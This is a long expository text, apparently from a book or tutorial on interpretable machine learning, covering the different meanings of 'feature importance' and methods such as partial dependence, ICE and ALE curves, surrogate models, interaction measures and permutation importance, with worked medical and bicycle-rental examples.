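These questions are second-hand, reported by designers at a single company who described what their users asked. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, studied users directly. They had 12 art historians think aloud while searching museum collections with an image-retrieval system, without prompting them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then matched the historians' remarks to the bank's 49 questions and had to add 11 more, such as which museum a picture came from, what a button did and who was responsible for the system.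 Answering those requires no explanation algorithm. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark.

A more serious ambiguity appears in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021). A hospital wanted a model to predict which patients would have emergencies such as an unplanned admission, and the designers asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about it. One participant asked what a patient's main risk factors were, and whether she could adjust the patient's care. The designers classified the question about care as "how to be that". Their guide recommends counterfactual algorithms for this category, which search for ways to change the model's prediction.

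But she wanted to change the patient's outcome, and a change that lowers the prediction may not improve it. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma died less often because they got intensive care, so such an algorithm could correctly report that a history of asthma would lower the predicted risk. "Main risk factors" could likewise mean either the features that raised this prediction or the conditions that put the patient in danger.

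### Which questions an explanation algorithm can answer

*Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) argues that much of the field avoids this problem by reasoning vaguely. Researchers typically claim that their algorithm gives a model some property, such as "explainability", and assume that the property contributes to a goal, such as trust. Most of these properties have no precise definition, so it is hard to tell what to expect from the algorithm.

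The paper proposes starting instead from what a user wants to know. For example, it distinguishes seven questions a user might have about a spam filter. It concludes that current algorithms can answer only one of these, which is how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. They can help with another question only if it reduces to this one.

Answering even this core question poses two challenges. The simple function has to stay close to the model (the approximation challenge), and its attributes have to mean something to the user (the translation challenge). For the bicycle forest, translation is trivial because temperature and humidity already have names, but approximation is hard. For an image classifier, both are hard because its inputs are pixels. A four-leaf decision tree poses neither challenge, while for some models no simple function may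 come close. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues make the same argument in a later journal version, *What do algorithms explain?*

The argument fits surrogate models and rule lists very well, but it fits importance scores less well. Eight scores for the bicycle forest don't form a function that produces a forecast for a given day, and the shuffling score doesn't depend on the model alone. So "only one question" is probably too strict, but the demand behind it is reasonable. An analyst should be able to show that a question reduces to what an algorithm computes before she uses the algorithm to answer it. She can't do that for "which features matter?" until she has defined "matter".

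### Five ways for a feature not to matter

Statisticians commonly make a vague claim about an effect precise by defining what it would mean for the effect to be absent. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) applies this approach to features, giving several definitions of an irrelevant feature. A feature matters, in a given sense, if it does not meet the corresponding definition.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example that helps compare the definitions. A doctor has measurements of several biomarkers, such as the levels of certain proteins in the blood, and knows which patients have a disease. We write $Y$ for the disease, $X_j$ for one biomarker and $X_{-j}$ for all the others.

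The marker is **marginally** irrelevant if it carries no information about the disease when taken alone:

$$Y \perp X_j$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". If $X_j \perp Y$, patients with a high level of the marker are exactly as likely to be ill as patients with a low level. Equivalently, the mutual information $I(X_j;Y)$ is zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

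It is **conditionally** irrelevant if it carries no information beyond what the other markers already give:

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

Among patients who agree on every other marker, this one then makes no difference to the probability of disease.

The **risk-based** definition is about prediction error, and "risk" here means expected loss. The analyst chooses a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear regressions, and a loss $L$. The marker is irrelevant if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it:

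$$\inf_{g\in\mathcal F_{-j}} \mathbb E\big[L(Y,g(X_{-j}))\big]=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\big[L(Y,f(X))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal F_{-j}$ is the set of models in the class that do not use the marker, and "inf" is the lowest expected loss that a class can reach or approach.

A marker is **functionally** irrelevant to a prediction function $f$ if changing its value never changes the prediction. There is then a function $g$ of the other markers such that

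$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all } x$$

This definition doesn't involve the disease or how common any combination of values is. It also has a local version, in which the equation only has to hold for inputs close to those of one patient, so a marker can be irrelevant for her and still matter for someone else.

Finally, the marker is **causally** irrelevant if setting it to a different value would leave the distribution of the disease unchanged:

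$$P\big(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=a)\big)=P\big(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=b)\big)\quad\text{for all } a,b$$

The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the marker to that value, for example with a drug. Selecting patients who already have that value can give a different answer.

### Where the meanings come apart

Toss two fair coins and let $Y$ be 1 if they land differently and 0 if they land the same. This is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. $Y$ is 1 with probability one half whether the first coin lands heads or tails, so the first coin is marginally irrelevant, and by symmetry so is the second. But once we know how the second coin landed, the first determines $Y$. The first coin therefore gives 0 bits of information about $Y$ on its own and 1 bit when we already know the second.

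A doctor would be in this position if a disease occurred exactly when one of two markers was high and the other low, and each marker was high in half of her patients, independently of the other. If she screened the markers one at a time, she would discard both.

A feature can also be marginally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$. The copy is informative by itself but adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. Since neither kind of association implies the other, they warn that no single importance score can give insight into more than one kind.

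Exact copies cause a different problem. Suppose two laboratories measure the same protein and always get the same number, so that $X_1=X_2$, and the outcome $Y$ is also that number. Each measurement is conditionally irrelevant because the other contains the same information, so the doctor can drop either one, but not both, without losing information about $Y$. A ranking based on conditional association would put both at the bottom, although together they determine the outcome.

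Now compare two models of this outcome:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x_1,x_2)=x_2$$

The models $f$ and $h$ make identical predictions for every patient, yet $X_1$ is functionally relevant to $f$ and not to $h$. They differ only on inputs that never occur, such as $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, for which $f$ returns 1 and $h$ returns 0. No amount of patient data could therefore show that one model is right about $X_1$ and the other wrong.

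A feature can be causally relevant but conditionally irrelevant when it acts through another feature. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain, $X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$, in which $X$ affects $M$, and $M$ affects $Y$. Suppose salt intake affects the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure. Salt is then causally relevant, and advising patients to eat less of it would prevent strokes. But in a dataset that includes blood pressure, salt is conditionally irrelevant, because once we know a patient's blood pressure, knowing her salt intake doesn't improve the prediction of her risk. If blood pressure were missing from the dataset, salt would be conditionally relevant, so conditional relevance depends on which other features were measured.

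A marker can also be an excellent predictor without being a cause. A protein that leaks into the blood from damaged tissue may indicate the damage better than anything else, but removing it from the blood would not repair the tissue.

The XOR example shows a weakness in the causal definition. Turning one coin over always changes $Y$, so the coin is a cause in the ordinary sense. But $Y$ is 1 with probability one half whether the coin is forced to land heads or tails, so the coin is causally irrelevant by the formula above. Raskutti and colleagues list such features as causally relevant in their simulations, which agrees with common sense but not with their definition. A doctor could meet the same problem with a drug that cures half of her patients and harms the other half. The average over all patients would hide an effect that matters to each of them, so she would need to ask about causal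 effects within groups.

These separations also occur in real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of breast tumour using 300 molecular features of 461 samples. The predicted probabilities changed sharply with the level of a protein called beta-catenin, so it was functionally relevant to the forest. But knockoffs, a procedure that selects features by conditional association, did not select it. The forest's average prediction hardly changed with one microRNA, a short molecule that regulates genes, yet knockoffs ranked it highly. Most features in these data were strongly correlated with at least one other feature, so it isn't surprising that the forest relied on a protein that added little information to the rest. With only 461 samples, though, knockoffs could also have missed a real association.

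The same distinctions apply to disputes about discrimination, over whether race or sex matters to a model's predictions. The prediction now takes the place of the outcome $Y$. A score that never takes race as an input automatically passes the functional test. It can still fail demographic parity, a marginal criterion that requires predictions to be independent of race, if its other inputs are correlated with race. Equalised odds is a conditional criterion that requires independence among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness is a causal criterion that requires the prediction to stay the same under a hypothetical change of race. ProPublica's accusation that COMPAS depended on race was a claim of functional relevance.

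### When the meanings coincide

A method designed for one meaning can sometimes answer a question about another. Raskutti and colleagues prove four results about when this is legitimate. Their conditions are sufficient, so two meanings may also agree in cases that the results don't cover.

Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. Patients who got a high dose are comparable to those who got a low dose, so any difference in their outcomes comes from the dose. This holds only for doses that the trial could have assigned, and it doesn't extend to conditional irrelevance. If a trial randomised salt intake and then recorded blood pressure, salt would still add nothing to the prediction once the analyst knew the blood pressure.

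Conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the class of models contains the true probabilities of the outcome given the features and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as logarithmic loss. Only the true probabilities minimise the expected value of such a loss.

Body mass index shows what happens when the class is too small. It is weight divided by the square of height, so it adds no information for a doctor who has both. A linear regression can't divide one feature by the square of another, however, so its predictions may improve when it gets the index as a separate input. Raskutti and colleagues give an example that is easier to calculate. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $X_2=X_1^2$ and $Y=X_2$. A linear model with both features predicts perfectly. Without $X_2$, the best it can do is to predict the average, 1/3, every time, with an expected squared error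 of

$$\mathbb E[X_1^4]-\mathbb E[X_1^2]^2=\tfrac15-\tfrac19=\tfrac{4}{45}\approx 0.09$$

So $X_2$ is conditionally irrelevant but matters a great deal to linear models. A more flexible class of models could compute $X_1^2$ from $X_1$ and predict just as well without $X_2$.

The choice of loss matters because a model minimizes expected squared error by predicting the average outcome correctly. Suppose a marker doesn't affect patients' average recovery time but makes individual recovery times much less predictable. The marker is conditionally relevant, and a doctor would want to know about it, but leaving it out doesn't increase the lowest achievable squared error.

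Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the features determine the outcome exactly through the function $f$, $f$ is reasonably smooth, and the feature can still vary when all the others are fixed. A feature with an exact copy among the others violates the last condition. The first condition is demanding because it requires $f$ to be the true mechanism. A hospital's fitted model at best approximates that mechanism, and it can ignore a useful marker or rely on a useless one.

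The fourth result concerns features that are independent of one another. In that case, a conditionally irrelevant feature is also marginally irrelevant. Averaging over the other features gives

$$P(Y\mid X_j=x_j)=\int P(Y\mid x_{-j})\,dP(x_{-j})$$

and $x_j$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The reverse fails even for independent features, as the two coins show, unless one also rules out interactions of that kind.

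In observational medical data, hardly any of these conditions hold. Markers are correlated, nobody assigned them at random, and many other models might have fitted the data about as well. The doctor should therefore expect the answer to depend on which of the five meanings she uses.

### The model, the learner and the data-generating process

Even when the meaning of importance is settled, a question about it can concern different things. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for computing importance scores.

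"Which features matter?" can be a question about three different things. The first is the fitted model, the particular function a hospital has installed. The second is the learner, the procedure that turns a training set into a model, such as "grow a random forest with these settings". The third is the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produced the patients' markers and diagnoses.

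Suppose two laboratories measure the same protein, each with small errors of its own. Whether laboratory B's figure matters depends on whether the question is about one trained model, the learner, or the data-generating process. A decision tree trained on this year's patients might use only laboratory A's figure, in which case B's has no effect on that tree's predictions. If the hospital trained the tree again on a new sample of patients, it might use B's figure instead, so the learner may rely on each laboratory about half of the time. In the data-generating process, each figure adds a little information to the other, because the average of two imperfect measurements is more accurate than either one.

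To study a fitted model, the analyst evaluates it on test data without changing it. To study a learner, she trains it repeatedly on resampled data and examines all the resulting models. To study the data-generating process, she would ideally analyse the best possible prediction function, which for squared error is the average outcome among patients with the same features, $\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$. This function is unknown, so Burk and colleagues recommend approximating it with a strong learner that searches over many kinds of model. They acknowledge that in practice this is very similar to studying a learner, except that building the models usually takes more resources. A claim about the data-generating process made this way therefore combines a result about a learner with the assumption that the learner came close to the best function.

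In Breiman's hepatitis example, the random forest and the logistic regression depended on different variables. Both findings can be true of their respective models. They conflict only if we take each to show which variables are informative about hepatitis.

Of the five meanings, marginal, conditional and causal relevance are properties of the data-generating process, and their definitions don't involve a model. Functional relevance is a property of whichever function the analyst puts in the formula, usually the fitted model. Risk-based relevance depends on both the process and a class of models, and it assumes that the analyst can find the best model in that class. She probably can't do that with only 200 patients. A weakly informative marker may then make a learner's predictions worse, because the learner fits chance patterns in the data, even though the best model in the class would use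 the marker.

### From the doctor's question to a meaning and an object

Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods and gave their reasons. Most relied on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition. It would be better to choose a meaning and an object first, then look for a method that fits both.

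The doctor in their example wants to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, whether the best predictions require measuring a particular one, and whether some set of other markers could replace it. The last question requires a variant of the conditional meaning, $Y\perp X_j\mid X_G$, where $G$ is a set of markers that she chooses. The answer can depend on which set she chooses. For example, two cheap blood tests may together make an expensive scan redundant even though neither does alone.

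If she also wants to know which marker matters *most*, she needs a numerical measure of importance as well as a definition of irrelevance. Several measures can fit the same definition, and they may agree on which markers score zero but rank the rest differently. For example, squared error gives more weight than absolute error to a marker that prevents a few very large mistakes. She should therefore choose a loss that reflects which mistakes are worst for her patients.

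| The doctor's question | Meaning of "matters" | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Does this marker, taken alone, tell me anything about the disease? | Marginal | Data-generating process |
| Does it tell me anything that all my other markers don't? | Conditional on all other markers | Data-generating process |
| Could these two blood tests replace it? | Conditional on the two tests | Data-generating process |
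| If we stop measuring it and train the model again, will predictions get worse? | Risk-based | Learner |
| Does the model installed in our clinic use it at all? | Functional, global | Fitted model |
| Would a slightly different value have changed this patient's score? | Functional, local | Fitted model |
| Would models trained on other samples of our patients use it too? | Functional | Learner |
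| Would lowering it with a drug make patients less likely to fall ill? | Causal | Data-generating process |

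## Describing how the model turns inputs into predictions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. Simulatability means that a person, such as a doctor, can work out the model's predictions herself. Decomposability means that she can understand what each part of the model does. Algorithmic transparency means that she has some assurance about the procedure that produced the model. A model can have one of these without the others.

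### Three senses of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take a case and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The four-leaf tree for bicycle rentals easily meets this standard. Lipton points out that a model can be large even when a single prediction takes little work. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten comparisons for any case, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Billa and colleagues capped the depth of the standard decision trees in their comparison to keep them simulatable.

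A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Caruana's pneumonia model comes close, since a doctor can read each of its 56 graphs separately. A linear regression is less decomposable than it looks, because the meaning of a coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age and immune deficiency, presumably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. *Scope of Interpretability*, from an older edition of Molnar's textbook, gives a similar example of a house price model with a negative weight for the number of rooms. The model also uses floor area, so the weight applies to houses of the same size, where buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms.

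Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. Training a linear regression provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such proof for deep neural networks. For most purposes, this is the weakest of the three kinds of transparency. A person can understand how a random forest grows its trees and averages their predictions without knowing how a particular forest uses an input such as temperature to make predictions.

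An explanation layer provides none of these in full, because it describes only how a model's outputs relate to its inputs. A temperature curve isn't enough to compute Saturday's forecast, isn't a component of the forest, and doesn't show how training went. Two models with different internals get identical curves if they make identical predictions. This is a limitation for anyone studying the mechanism, but it doesn't matter to someone who only cares about the forecasts.

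### Partial dependence

The temperature curve for the bicycle forest was a partial dependence curve, a method that Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For feature $j$, the definition and the estimate from $n$ recorded cases are

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x)=\mathbb E\big[\hat f(x,X_{-j})\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(x,x_{i,-j})$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the recorded values of the other features in case $i$. If the model is additive, so that $\hat f(x)=g(x_j)+h(x_{-j})$, the curve is exactly $g$ plus a constant. In that case it's hard to ask for a better summary.

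Most flexible models aren't additive, so averaging their predictions into a partial dependence curve can hide effects that go in opposite directions. The curve also depends on predictions for combinations of features that never occur, such as a January day at 30 degrees. Plotting a separate curve for each observation addresses the first problem, and accumulated local effects address the second.

### Individual curves

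Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one line per case, $\hat f(x,x_{i,-j})$ as a function of $x$, instead of averaging over cases. They called these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In an additive model, all the lines are parallel. Lines that cross or fan out show that the feature's effect depends on other features.

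They tried this on data from 156 patients in a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A flexible model predicted each patient's score on a standard depression scale after 15 weeks. On average, the model predicted the same score for both treatments, so the partial dependence curve for treatment was flat and hid the differences between patients. Switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically large difference. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

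The lines often start at very different heights, which makes their slopes hard to compare. A common fix is to subtract from each line its value at the feature's lowest value, so that all the lines start at zero. With thousands of cases, the lines also cover one another, as *VINE* (2019) describes, and the analyst may have to plot only a sample.

Individual curves can reveal unrealistic combinations of feature values, but they don't remove them. Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve at the case's actual value, and the rest of the curve is hypothetical. In one simulation, they trained a random forest on data in which two features were never both positive. The forest's predictions kept rising in the region where both were positive, but the curves had no marks there because the region contained no data.

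### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how badly unrealistic combinations of inputs can distort partial dependence. Apley generated 200 cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were nearly equal, with the outcome $x_1+x_2^2$, and trained a regression tree with 100 leaves. The correct curve for $x_1$ is a straight line. But computing partial dependence at $x_1=0.2$ requires pairing 0.2 with every observed value of $x_2$, including values near 1. The tree had no data for those combinations and its predictions for them were much too high, so the curve was also too high.

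Averaging the predictions only over cases whose $x_1$ is close to 0.2 avoids the empty regions but mixes the effects of the two features. Since $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, the resulting curve is roughly $x_1+x_1^2$, and the effect of $x_2$ appears as part of the effect of $x_1$.

Apley's solution is to average differences in predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For bicycle rentals, the analyst takes only the days between, say, 10 and 12 degrees. She predicts each day's rentals at 12 degrees and at 10 degrees with everything else unchanged, subtracts, and averages the differences. She does the same for each of the other intervals, then adds up the averages from the coldest interval to the warmest. No January day ever gets a temperature of 30 degrees. With interval boundaries $z_0,z_1,\dots$ and $n_k$ cases in interval $I_k$, the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is

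$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in I_k}\Big[\hat f(z_k,x_{i,-j})-\hat f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\Big]-c$$

where $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data. In Apley's example each difference is $(z_k+x_2^2)-(z_{k-1}+x_2^2)=z_k-z_{k-1}$. The $x_2$ term cancels, leaving the straight line. He also repeated the experiment 50 times with neural networks and noisy outcomes. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were useless. ALE is cheaper as well. It needs two predictions per case however fine the grid, compared with 50 per case for partial dependence on a grid of 50 values.

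ALE also has trouble when two features are exact copies of each other, because even a small change to one of them produces cases unlike any in the data. For the two equivalent models of the duplicated protein measurement, $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ and $x_2$, the ALE curves for $x_1$ have slopes of ½ and 0. ALE estimates can also be noisy, because each interval uses only the cases that fall within it. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared curves computed on all 1,250 simulated records, which were also the training data, with curves computed on a held-out fifth. For a deliberately overfitted boosted-tree model, the variance of one feature's ALE curve was 1.0 with the training data and 4.7 with the held-out data, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for its partial dependence curve. They found hardly any bias from using the training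 data, so for effect curves the larger sample is usually the better choice. Averaging curves over several cross-validation models often worked even better, particularly when the models overfitted.

### Surrogate models and fidelity

To build a global surrogate, the analyst runs the recorded cases through the opaque model, then trains a small tree, a rule list or a linear model on the opaque model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. Craven and Shavlik extracted trees from neural networks this way in the mid-1990s, with a method called TREPAN. A surrogate tree shows how several features combine, which a set of separate curves can't do.

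The usual measure of fidelity for numerical predictions is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate $g$ reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average prediction. For yes-or-no predictions, analysts often report the percentage of cases in which the surrogate and the original model agree. The formula doesn't include the true outcomes, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that predicts poorly.

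A surrogate also has to be faithful on new cases, because it can overfit the model's predictions just as a model can overfit outcomes. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, approximated a neural network with ten features by a sum of ten curves and 45 pairwise terms. The surrogate missed 0.12 percent of the variance in the network's predictions on the training data and 0.53 percent on test data, which is still very small but more than four times as much.

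In principle, a surrogate can match a forest perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest or boosted-tree model into the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions for every input. Even that tree may be far too large to read. Short surrogates have to leave something out, and $R^2$ does not show where. Suppose a surrogate matches the model exactly for 95 percent of patients and is wrong by a full standard deviation of the predictions for the other 5 percent. The average squared error is 0.05 of the variance, so $R^2$ is 0.95. If the 5 percent are all elderly women with a particular kind of stroke, the surrogate is seriously misleading about every one of them.

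An experiment with models that predict death or disability in stroke patients suggests that this can happen in practice. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained such models and planted faults in copies of them. In each of eight copies, they lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup containing 6 to 13 percent of patients, such as women with a certain loss of vision. This change reduces a 50 percent risk to 27 percent. They fitted a surrogate with 42 terms to every model, and its $R^2$ was never below 0.904. The surrogate had no term for any of the eight combinations of traits that defined the subgroups, so it could reproduce at most part of the shift, but an analyst who saw only the $R^2$ would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

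A language model, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote surrogates in this study, using only the models' predictions. Its surrogates had a higher average $R^2$ (0.976, compared with 0.959 for the 42-term version), but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance.

The obvious remedy is to check where the surrogate errs. Liu and Yang wrote a program that searched for groups of patients whose predictions differed from what the features implied separately, and it found all eight subgroups. The search was easier because they knew what kind of fault to look for. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may obscure distinct regimes in the model's behaviour, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

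### A product of two features

A model simple enough to analyse by hand can defeat several of these methods at once. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

where $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $x_1$. Suppose the true outcome is also $x_1x_2$, so the model makes no errors.

The partial dependence of $x_1$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_1(x_1)=\tfrac12(x_1)+\tfrac12(-x_1)=0$$

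for every value of $x_1$, which is a flat line. The ALE curve is flat too, because the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel in every interval. The individual curves aren't flat at all. Half of them rise with slope 1 and the other half fall with slope −1.

Now fit a linear surrogate. The features are uncorrelated, so each coefficient is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the model's prediction:

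$$\mathbb E[X_1\cdot X_1X_2]=\mathbb E[X_1^2]\,\mathbb E[X_2]=0,\qquad \mathbb E[X_2\cdot X_1X_2]=\mathbb E[X_1]\,\mathbb E[X_2^2]=0$$

The best linear surrogate predicts 0 for everyone, and its $R^2$ is 0. In this case, the analyst can tell from the fidelity score not to use the surrogate.

Finally, shuffle $x_1$, as in permutation importance. Each case gets an unrelated value $X_1'$ from another case, and the average squared error becomes

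$$\mathbb E\big[(X_1X_2-X_1'X_2)^2\big]=\mathbb E[X_2^2]\;\mathbb E\big[(X_1-X_1')^2\big]=1\cdot(1+1)=2$$

The error was 0 before shuffling, so $x_1$ has an importance of 2. That is large, since always predicting 0 would give an error of only 1.

The effect curve and the importance score have to be read together. An analyst who saw only the curve would conclude that $x_1$ does nothing. The score shows that $x_1$ matters but not how, since the much simpler model $f=x_1$ also gives it a score of exactly 2, with a partial dependence curve that rises steadily. A flat curve with a high score is a sign of opposing effects, and the individual curves are the next thing to look at. A feature can also have a steep curve and a low score, for example if the curve is steep only at temperatures that hardly ever occur.

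Apley considers the same product when both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence curve is still flat. For ALE, the local slope is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among cases with a given $x_1$, and adding up these slopes gives the parabola $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$. (Apley's text omits the factor of one half.) The prediction for any individual case changes linearly with $x_1$, but the ALE curve need not match any single case because it joins small steps from different cases. Apley doubts that either curve means much on its own when the interaction is this strong, and recommends looking at the two features together.

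### Finding interactions

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A functional decomposition makes this precise by splitting the model into a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair, and so on. With three features, the terms are

$$f=g_0+g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+g_3(x_3)+g_{12}(x_1,x_2)+g_{13}(x_1,x_3)+g_{23}(x_2,x_3)+g_{123}(x_1,x_2,x_3)$$

One way to compute the terms uses partial dependence. The constant $g_0$ is the average prediction, and $g_j$ is the partial dependence curve minus that constant. The surface $g_{jl}$ is the joint partial dependence of the two features minus $g_0$, $g_j$ and $g_l$. For the product $x_1x_2$, the terms $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are zero, so $g_{12}$ is the entire model.

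The decomposition also explains why the score and the curve disagreed. If the features are independent and the model's predictions equal the true average outcomes, shuffling feature $j$ raises the squared error by twice the summed variance of *all* terms that contain $j$. The effect curve shows only one of those terms.

A complete decomposition of a model with eight features has 255 terms besides the constant, so analysts usually keep only the 36 terms that involve one or two features. When features are correlated, the terms depend on the averaging method. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) contrasts marginal averaging, which partial dependence uses and which is "true to the model", with conditional averaging, which is "true to the data".

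Friedman's H-statistic condenses a pair's interaction into one number. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define it as

$$H_{jl}^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_{ij},x_{il})-\mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij})-\mathrm{PD}_l(x_{il})\big]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_{ij},x_{il})^2}$$

after centring each partial dependence function to have mean zero. It is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate curves miss. An additive model gives 0, and the product gives 1, the highest value possible when features are independent.

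An interaction can have a high H and still matter little to the predictions. In the model $100x_3+0.01x_1x_2$, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ has an H of 1 because the denominator contains only that pair's joint effect. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions instead if the analyst wants to focus on influential interactions.

H can also detect interactions that exist in the model but not in the world. If the outcome depends on $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ is almost a copy of $x_1$, a model may learn $x_1x_2$ instead and predict just as well. Even without such copies, chance patterns in a finite sample can produce a positive H. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H with the values it would take if there were no interactions. They fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions to create artificial outcomes, retrain the full model on these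 outcomes, and recompute H. They repeat this many times to see how large H gets by chance.

Goldstein and colleagues apply the same idea to individual curves, but have a person compare plots instead of computing a statistic. They hide the real plot among 19 plots from artificial data without the interaction. If a viewer picks out the real one, that is evidence of the interaction at the 5 percent level. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial but much harder for a dataset on white wine.

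None of these numbers describes the form of an interaction. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover it from the same small differences that ALE uses. Among cases with the same value of $x_1$, the local slope for $x_1$ can vary only because of interactions. The method therefore divides the range of $x_1$ into intervals and, in each one, fits an additive model that predicts the slope from the other features. In the product example, the slope is +1 when $x_2$ is +1 and −1 when $x_2$ is −1, and the fitted model would recover both values. If the fitted curves are the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in $x_1$. If they have the same shape but different sizes, the interaction is a function of $x_1$ multiplied by a function of the other feature. Otherwise, each interval needs its own curve.

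In simulations with independent features and only pairwise interactions, this method identified the type of every interaction correctly. Correlated features and three-way interactions made it less reliable, particularly at recognising products. The researchers also applied it to a boosted-tree model of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, which explained 92 percent of the variance on test data. The effect of sunlight depended on the hour and the temperature. The model predicted extra consumption when daytime sunlight was weak, probably because people turn on the lights, and when strong sunlight came with high temperatures, which fits the use of air conditioning. An average curve for sunlight would have blended these patterns.

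## Ranking features across a whole dataset

An effect curve describes one feature at a time. To compare features, analysts usually give each one a single score for the whole dataset and rank them by it. Most of these scores measure how much worse the predictions become without the information in a feature. Analysts can measure this by shuffling the feature's values, replacing them with generated values that fit the other features, retraining the model without the feature, or averaging what it adds to many sets of other features.

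### An example with four features

Burk and colleagues use a simulated dataset that is simple enough for us to work out every score by hand. The outcome is

$$Y=2x_1+x_3+\varepsilon$$

The four features are normally distributed with variance 1. The correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.8, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent of everything else. The noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.04. We assume that the model has learned the true relationship, $f=2x_1+x_3$, and that the loss is squared error. The model then has an expected loss of 0.04. Always predicting the average outcome would give an expected loss of 4 + 1 + 0.04, or 5.04.

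Clearly $x_1$ matters and $x_4$ doesn't, but $x_2$ is harder to judge. The model ignores it, and it plays no part in producing $Y$. However, its correlation with $Y$ is about 0.71, so $x_2$ alone would give fairly good predictions.

### Shuffling a feature

Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the shuffling score that Breiman used on the hepatitis data. As a formula, it is the loss after shuffling minus the loss before:

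$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb E\big[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb E\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for the other features. Each shuffle is random, so she repeats it several times and averages the results. She never retrains the model and only has to compute new predictions for each shuffle.

In the example, shuffling $x_1$ gives each case an unrelated value $\tilde x_1$, which changes its prediction by $2(x_1-\tilde x_1)$. Two independent values with variance 1 have a difference with variance 2, so

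$$\mathrm{PFI}_1=2^2\cdot\mathbb E\big[(x_1-\tilde x_1)^2\big]=4\cdot 2=8$$

The same calculation gives $x_3$ a score of 1 · 2 = 2. The model doesn't use $x_2$ or $x_4$, so both score 0. More generally, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for linear models fitted by least squares, a feature's expected PFI is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, however strongly the features are correlated.

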